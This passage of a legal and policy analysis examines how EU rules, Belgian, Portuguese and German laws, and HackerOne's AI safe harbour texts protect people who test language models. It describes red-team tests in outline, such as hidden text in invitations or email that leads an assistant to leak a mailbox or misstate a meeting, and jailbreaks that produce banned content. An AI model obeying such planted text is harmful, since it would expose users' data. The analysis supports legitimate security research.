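Few people who report hidden text will be evaluators under the code, however. Companies select evaluators using published criteria and give them access to study systemic risks. The code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company can also withhold access if it shows that its model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed. Someone who opens an ordinary account, finds that an invitation misleads the assistant and writes to the vendor has not been selected as an evaluator. The code does not clearly protect her, and neither a court nor the Commission appears to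 have ruled that it does.

The code therefore reverses the usual ranking of the four test reports. Banned-content ranks lowest under most vendors' rules, but a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon concerns a systemic risk, and a selected evaluator who finds one has a written promise against retaliation. Data-theft ranks highest with vendors but falls outside the code unless somebody can connect it to one of the four risks. An evaluator probably could not enforce the promise herself. She could complain to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, and a company that broke the code would find it harder to cite it as evidence of compliance.

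### National laws that protect researchers

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires every member state to name a response team that can mediate between finders and vendors. Its recitals encourage states to protect researchers from prosecution and civil claims but do not oblige them to. The CyberUp Campaign lists Belgium, France, Germany, Malta and Portugal among the countries that already protect researchers. The list overstates Germany's protections if it relies on the justice ministry's draft law of November 2024, which lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised to try again.

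| | Belgium (2024 law) | Portugal (Decree-Law 125/2025) | Germany (2024 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No intent to defraud or harm | Only to find vulnerabilities and improve security; no gain beyond normal professional pay | To find a security gap and tell someone who can fix it |
| Limits on testing | Only what is necessary and proportionate | Only what is necessary; no malware, denial of service, phishing or social engineering | Only what is necessary to establish the gap |
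| Reporting | Brief notice within 24 hours and a full one within 72, to the organisation and the national response team | Immediately, to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre | To the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office |
| Afterwards | No publication without the response team's consent | Delete any data within 10 days of the fix | No equivalent condition |

All three go further than the British plans. They protect anyone who meets their conditions, regardless of nationality or accreditation, and they let researchers do enough to confirm a finding. Confirmation arguably requires repeating an attack to measure its success rate, at least if the vendor has published a threshold.

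Belgium's deadlines suit bugs that work every time. A flaw in a language model may work only sometimes, which makes it hard to say when the 24 hours begin. The first odd reply might be chance, and the deadline may pass before a researcher has seen enough replies to be sure. A cautious researcher would send the brief notice after the first success and use the remaining two days to measure how often the attack works. Belgium's rule on publication is the most restrictive of the three because it gives a public body a veto, though that body has less self-interest in blocking publication than a vendor would.

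Portugal's conditions could leave some research on hidden text unprotected. They forbid social engineering, and Google put FireTail's calendar report in that category instead of treating it as a flaw. If a prosecutor adopted Google's description, the researcher would lose her protection. She would have a good defence if she sent the invitation to herself, because she deceived nobody. The conditions also limit financial gain. A salaried consultant is clearly safe, but it is unclear whether a $15,000 bounty is "normal" pay for someone who lives on bounties.

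Belgium and Portugal adopted their rules as part of their NIS2 legislation. The directive defines a vulnerability much as the Cyber Resilience Act does, but it covers services as well as products, so it includes flaws in hosted chatbots. A flaw that lets invisible text make a model leak a mailbox should qualify under either the Belgian or the Portuguese law, and one that makes it misstate a meeting probably should too. The German draft is at least as broad, since it covered a vulnerability "or other security risk" in an IT system. It is doubtful whether a jailbreak that harms nobody in the conversation would qualify under any of the three. No published decision in these countries appears to deal with a language model.

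German researchers have more reason than most to want the reform. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he had found in a company's software to enter its database, where he discovered that customers' data was exposed. The German offence requires that someone overcome a protection against access. The court decided that using the password met this requirement, but using hidden text to instruct an assistant might not, because the assistant already has access to the mailbox. A defendant could make that argument under current law, but it is untested.

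These statutes also offer no protection from foreign law. A Belgian researcher who tests a model on American servers could still face liability under American law and a ban by the vendor.

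## HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

The law gives most people who test language models little certain protection, so they depend largely on what the vendor promises. On 20 January 2026, HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes for Anthropic and many other companies, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A vendor that adopts it agrees not to sue people for good-faith AI research, including research on jailbreaks and other behaviour that many vendors refuse to call a vulnerability. The vendor does not agree to leave the researcher's account open, which academics had asked for two years earlier.

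### The 2024 proposal

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. The companies' terms of service generally prohibited jailbreaks and similar tests, and did not make clear when research was exempt. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no safe harbour. The other four companies had safe harbours, but these mostly covered conventional flaws such as unauthorised access to an account. Meta and Anthropic also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

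Researchers had even less protection against losing their accounts. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any evidence of an appeals process. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney did this most often, so having an appeals process evidently does not prevent suspensions.

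The findings about policies are fairly solid because they rest on published documents. The evidence that the policies discouraged research is weaker. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, and Midjourney had banned one of the authors, Reid Southen. But the sample leaves out people who were too worried to start, so it could understate the problem. Some researchers apparently chose milder topics to avoid trouble, such as testing text instead of tool use. That is unfortunate for work on hidden text, which does the most damage when a model has tools.

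Some of this has changed since 2024. OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. It has since opened its safety bounty, and Anthropic, which had no public bounty in the 2024 comparison, has started one. Google's general and abuse rules still lack a promise not to sue, and none of the three companies clearly promises ordinary researchers that their accounts will stay open.

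Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive conflicting terms and not sue. Under the technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal, and reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake. Both would cover research into any behaviour the company's usage policy forbids. In return, researchers would test only in-scope systems, report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

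A company could run the technical safe harbour by letting universities and non-profit organisations vet researchers in advance and give them access keys. Each organisation would be responsible for any misuse of its keys. Alternatively, the company could review suspensions afterwards, ideally with independent help. Vetting in advance would suit academics better than independent researchers like Marcus Graves, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

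More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for such protection. The Federation of American Scientists argued that few AI companies had kept their July 2023 White House promise to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published in the same month as HackerOne's text, recommends safe harbours that cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits. Developers could make most of these commitments in their own terms of service without legislation.

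### The two HackerOne texts

HackerOne launched the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, its standard promise for conventional security research, in November 2022 (HackerOne, 2022). The *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement* has a definition of good-faith research that closely follows the US Justice Department's. The later *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* has a new definition and several less obvious changes.

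| Subject | Gold Standard | AI research text |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher looks for | A security flaw or vulnerability | A potential flaw, vulnerability or unintended outcome |
| Who should mainly benefit | That class of devices or online services, or their users | The AI system, or its users |
| Main conditions | An active programme and a good-faith effort to follow its guidelines | An active programme, a system the vendor owns or controls, and a report to the vendor |
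| Terms of service | The vendor waives terms that conflict with the research | The vendor exempts the research from such terms "on a limited basis" |
| Legal action | The vendor will not sue or report the researcher | Same |
| Legal action by others | The vendor will make the researcher's good faith known | Same, if she asks and the vendor has the information |
| Account closure | No promise | No promise |

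The most useful change is the addition of "unintended outcome". Google treated FireTail's calendar report as social engineering, so under the Gold Standard a researcher repeating that test would have to argue that it concerned a security flaw. Under the AI text, she only needs to be investigating a potential unintended outcome. An assistant that misstates a meeting because a stranger told it to is a clear example. The word "potential" should also protect her if the vendor later decides that the behaviour was expected.

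The Gold Standard covers access solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction, which could worry someone who also hopes to publish a paper or earn a bounty. HackerOne also dropped the word "solely" from the AI text, which requires a good-faith purpose but does not require it to be the only one.

In other ways the AI text is narrower. The Gold Standard accepts research that benefits a class of services, whereas the AI text refers to the system under test and its users. This could be a problem for a researcher who tries the same invisible string on six companies' assistants mainly to warn the whole industry. She can reduce the problem by reporting her results to each company, which she would have to do anyway to receive the specific promises.

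The reporting condition creates a separate problem because many tests find nothing. The opening sentence of the AI text authorises good-faith research without mentioning a report, but the exemption from terms and the detailed promise not to sue apply only to research "reported to us". A cautious researcher could send a brief note about a failed test, but this would add to the workload of analysts who already receive too many reports. HackerOne could fix this by protecting research that she reports or would have reported if she had found something.

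HackerOne's AI safe harbour does not require researchers to keep their findings secret, while OpenAI's protects them only if they keep findings confidential until OpenAI authorises publication. A HackerOne programme can still impose secrecy through its own guidelines. Researchers who break those guidelines could lose the protection of the Gold Standard safe harbour, which requires them to make an effort to follow programme rules.

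HackerOne also gives examples of conduct that may not count as good faith, including withholding findings until the vendor pays, taking sensitive data unnecessarily, and copying a system to build a competitor. To avoid taking sensitive data, someone running the data-theft test should fill the victim's mailbox with invented data.

### Who has promised what

Suppose a chatbot's maker has adopted HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research, and a researcher pastes hidden text into the chatbot from her own account, in a test that affects only her. The maker has authorised the test, exempted it from conflicting terms and promised not to sue. HackerOne wrote the wording but makes no promise itself. Neither has promised to keep her account open. She could argue that the maker should not ban her under a term from which it exempted her, but Longpre and colleagues found that developers often reserve the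 right to close accounts without giving a reason.

For the data-theft test, she sends hidden text by email from one of her accounts to another. If a different company runs the email service, the chatbot's maker cannot authorise her use of it. The email company has made her no promises and could close her mailbox under its own rules. If it took legal action against her, the chatbot's maker would only have to confirm, at her request, that she had acted in good faith. Neither HackerOne text includes an offer to pay for her defence.

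GitHub protects researchers better than HackerOne does when a report affects another company. It will not share even an anonymous version of the report until it has told the researcher and the other company has committed in writing not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's identity only with her written permission. HackerOne's texts contain nothing similar. A researcher could avoid depending on a second company by testing an assistant whose maker also runs the email service.

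A product built on another company's model is the hardest case. Windsurf, for example, let programmers choose Claude inside its coding assistant. If the maker of such an assistant adopted the AI text, its promises would cover the systems it owns or controls. It controls the assistant's instructions, tools and filters, but not the model. HackerOne does not define "AI system", so a researcher could argue that the promise covers the whole assistant. The model's maker could answer that its model is a third-party system and that it has promised her nothing.

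The researcher's legal risk is probably small if she uses the assistant through its normal interface. The assistant's maker may have more to lose, because her prompts reach the model through its account with the model maker. If they break the model maker's usage policy, that account could be restricted, which would affect the whole product. The assistant's maker could therefore have a commercial reason to discourage tests it has formally authorised.

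Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward relevant reports to the model's maker or disclose which AI services they use and direct researchers to the right policy. They found that 48% of model providers had disclosure programmes for AI, compared with 17% of other AI vendors. A vendor that adopts HackerOne's text should also state whether its model supplier permits the testing, because researchers may not otherwise know whose permission they still need.

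### Whether exclusion removes permission

A programme may adopt a safe harbour and also list jailbreaks among the flaws it excludes. Anyone who runs the banned-content test under such a programme needs to know whether the vendor is withholding only the reward or also permission to test. This depends partly on which safe harbour clause the vendor uses. IBM (2025) has its own safe harbour policy, which is closer to HackerOne's Gold Standard than to HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research.

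| Clause | What it authorises | Is testing for an excluded flaw authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, AI text | Good-faith AI research on the vendor's own systems | Probably, if the product itself is in scope |
| HackerOne, Gold Standard | Good-faith security research | Only if it concerns a security flaw and the guidelines do not forbid the test |
| GitHub | Research consistent with its bounty policy | Unclear, though GitHub will forgive a violation it considers accidental or in good faith |
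| IBM | Good-faith security research that complies with its policy | Depends on the test method and on whether the flaw concerns security |

Her strongest argument comes from the AI text, which has no condition about following programme guidelines and covers flaws well beyond those that bounties normally reward. HackerOne tells customers that adopting a safe harbour does not change a programme's scope, which depends on the assets the programme includes. Since a jailbreak is a type of flaw and not an asset, excluding jailbreaks from the bounty should not remove an in-scope chatbot from scope.

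When a vendor excludes a whole product, however, a researcher should not assume that she has permission to test it. Piao and colleagues found that the shopping company Skroutz put its AI chatbot out of scope. If a company with such an exclusion adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour text, a researcher could point out that the company still owned the chatbot. But HackerOne's promise about bypassing technical protections applies to "the AI system in scope", and its guidance lets the vendor decide what is in scope.

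A vendor could also argue that a specific rule overrides the general promise. If the guidelines include "do not attempt jailbreaks", someone who tries one has ignored a direct instruction, and HackerOne gives no rule for resolving the conflict. The researcher's best reply is that HackerOne offers the AI text to cover problems such as safety bypasses and unintended outputs, so a vendor that adopts it and then forbids all testing for them has promised very little. She would still be wise to ask first, as HackerOne advises in both texts.

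A researcher has a much better case for safe harbour if the vendor only lists jailbreaks as ineligible than if it prohibits testing for them. The usual reasons for excluding AI flaws, such as poor reproducibility, are reasons not to pay for a report, but they don't show that the test would harm anyone. A ban on flooding a server with traffic is different because the test itself can cause damage. Without a clear prohibition, it is sensible to read an exclusion as limiting only payment.

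Vendors' lists of exclusions do not always distinguish between limits on testing and limits on rewards. Adobe, for example, presents its AI exclusions as a way for researchers to know "where the boundaries are before they start testing". A reader could reasonably conclude that Adobe was limiting the tests as well as the rewards.

GitHub's clause gives researchers less certainty than HackerOne's AI text. GitHub promises not to sue over accidental or good-faith violations or report them to the police, which should reassure most people. But a promise not to pursue violations is weaker protection than authorisation, especially in Britain, where the offence depends on whether the owner consented.

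IBM forbids certain methods, including social engineering and any test that compromises or exfiltrates data, rather than excluding certain flaws. If IBM took Google's view of hidden calendar text, it could treat the misleading-answer test as unauthorised. The researcher must also stop once she has established that a vulnerability exists, but IBM does not say how many attempts she may make to establish a flaw that works only some of the time.

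Automated testing can cause the same problem. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found that, of 590 programmes on the platform, 131 banned automated tools, 198 discouraged or restricted them, 259 did not mention them, and only two clearly allowed them. pwnkit, which makes an automated testing tool, sorted the policies by keyword search, so the figures are approximate. Under the Gold Standard, a researcher who scripts her runs despite a ban on automation could lose the safe harbour. The AI text has no such condition, but pwnkit reports that HackerOne treats breaking a programme's automation rules as a breach of HackerOne's own code of conduct, so she could risk her HackerOne account as well as her account with the vendor.

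The easiest solution is for vendors to publish a list of findings they will not pay for and a separate list of tests they forbid. Usually, the first would include jailbreaks that affect only the tester's own session, and the second would include attacks on other customers.

### Misuse, enforcement and control

Longpre and colleagues answer the common objection that criminals will claim to be researchers by arguing that protection depends on conduct, which can be judged afterwards. A person who steals data or never reports the flaw does not qualify, so a safe harbour gives criminals no extra protection. This answer works well for lawsuits, because a court has time to examine what happened.

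It works less well for account bans, which a vendor may have to impose before it knows who is behind the attempts. But the technical safe harbour lets the vendor suspend an account first and reinstate a researcher later, so the risk of misuse does not justify leaving account protection out of HackerOne's text altogether. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the trade-offs need more empirical study.

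Another objection is that the promises may be unenforceable. HackerOne describes a safe harbour statement as a binding commitment, but no court appears to have ruled on either of its texts. Even so, a researcher may never need to enforce the promise as a contract. If the vendor sued her for unauthorised access, she could cite the vendor's public statement that the access was authorised, and the vendor would have to explain why it did not apply to her.

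The statement would help less against criminal charges, because a vendor's promise does not bind prosecutors. Longpre and colleagues note that a company's safe harbour protects only against civil claims, and that generating some kinds of content is illegal even in a test. This matters most for the banned-content report, particularly with models that produce images or video.

Vendors can also withdraw a safe harbour. HackerOne's guidance tells customers that they may not remove the protection retroactively, but the promise they adopt does not include this rule. Once a programme has switched on the AI text, only a HackerOne account manager can switch it off. Both texts apply only while the programme is active, and programmes do close, as Anthropic's older one did. A researcher should save a dated copy of the programme's page before testing.

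The objection about who decides what counts as good faith is harder to answer. GitHub reserves the sole right to decide whether a violation of its policy was accidental or in good faith. Under HackerOne's fairer guidance, the vendor should not decide alone, and the two sides should look to best practices and standards if they cannot agree. But HackerOne names no independent person to settle a dispute, and the guidance is not part of the promise. AI research also has fewer settled practices to look to. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes generative AI as a field without well-established norms for disclosing flaws. Two honest people could easily disagree about whether a hundred jailbreak attempts were excessive.

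A vendor could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of tests it considers acceptable, including the number of attempts. For serious disputes, it could agree in advance to accept the opinion of an outside body, such as a university or a disclosure coordinator.

### Who has adopted the AI text

None of the four model makers whose rules decide the test reports appears to have announced adopting HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne named no adopters at launch. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but customers do not necessarily adopt the safe harbour, and the AI field on Anthropic's older programme is blank. OpenAI uses Bugcrowd, a competitor, while Google and Microsoft take reports through their own portals. These three could make the same promises in their own policies, but they would not display HackerOne's badge.

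CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing only if its sole purpose is to identify a reportable vulnerability, and only the minimum needed to prove it. This is closer to HackerOne's Gold Standard than to its AI safe harbour, and someone who measures how often an assistant gives misleading answers could find it restrictive. OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's questions.

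The Gold Standard had a more visible start than the AI text, with Kayak, GitLab and Yahoo trying it out at launch, according to Computer Weekly. By May 2026, 171 of the 590 programmes that pwnkit examined (29%) had adopted it. There is no comparable count for the AI text. Adoption of the AI text will probably be slower, because customers have to choose it, whereas HackerOne now switches on the Gold Standard by default for new programmes.

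HackerOne has a commercial interest in its AI safe harbour text. It sells bug bounties and AI testing, offers the text to its customers, and tells them that researchers may prefer programmes with a safe harbour badge. It also needs its customers' lawyers to accept the text, which may be one reason the text does not restrict account bans. This commercial interest does not make the promises less useful to researchers, but HackerOne's claim to have set the standard for AI testing is premature because no major model maker has publicly adopted the text.

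A researcher can check a programme's HackerOne page for the AI badge before she starts testing. The more common Gold Standard badge is not a substitute if she plans to test for jailbreaks or misleading answers.
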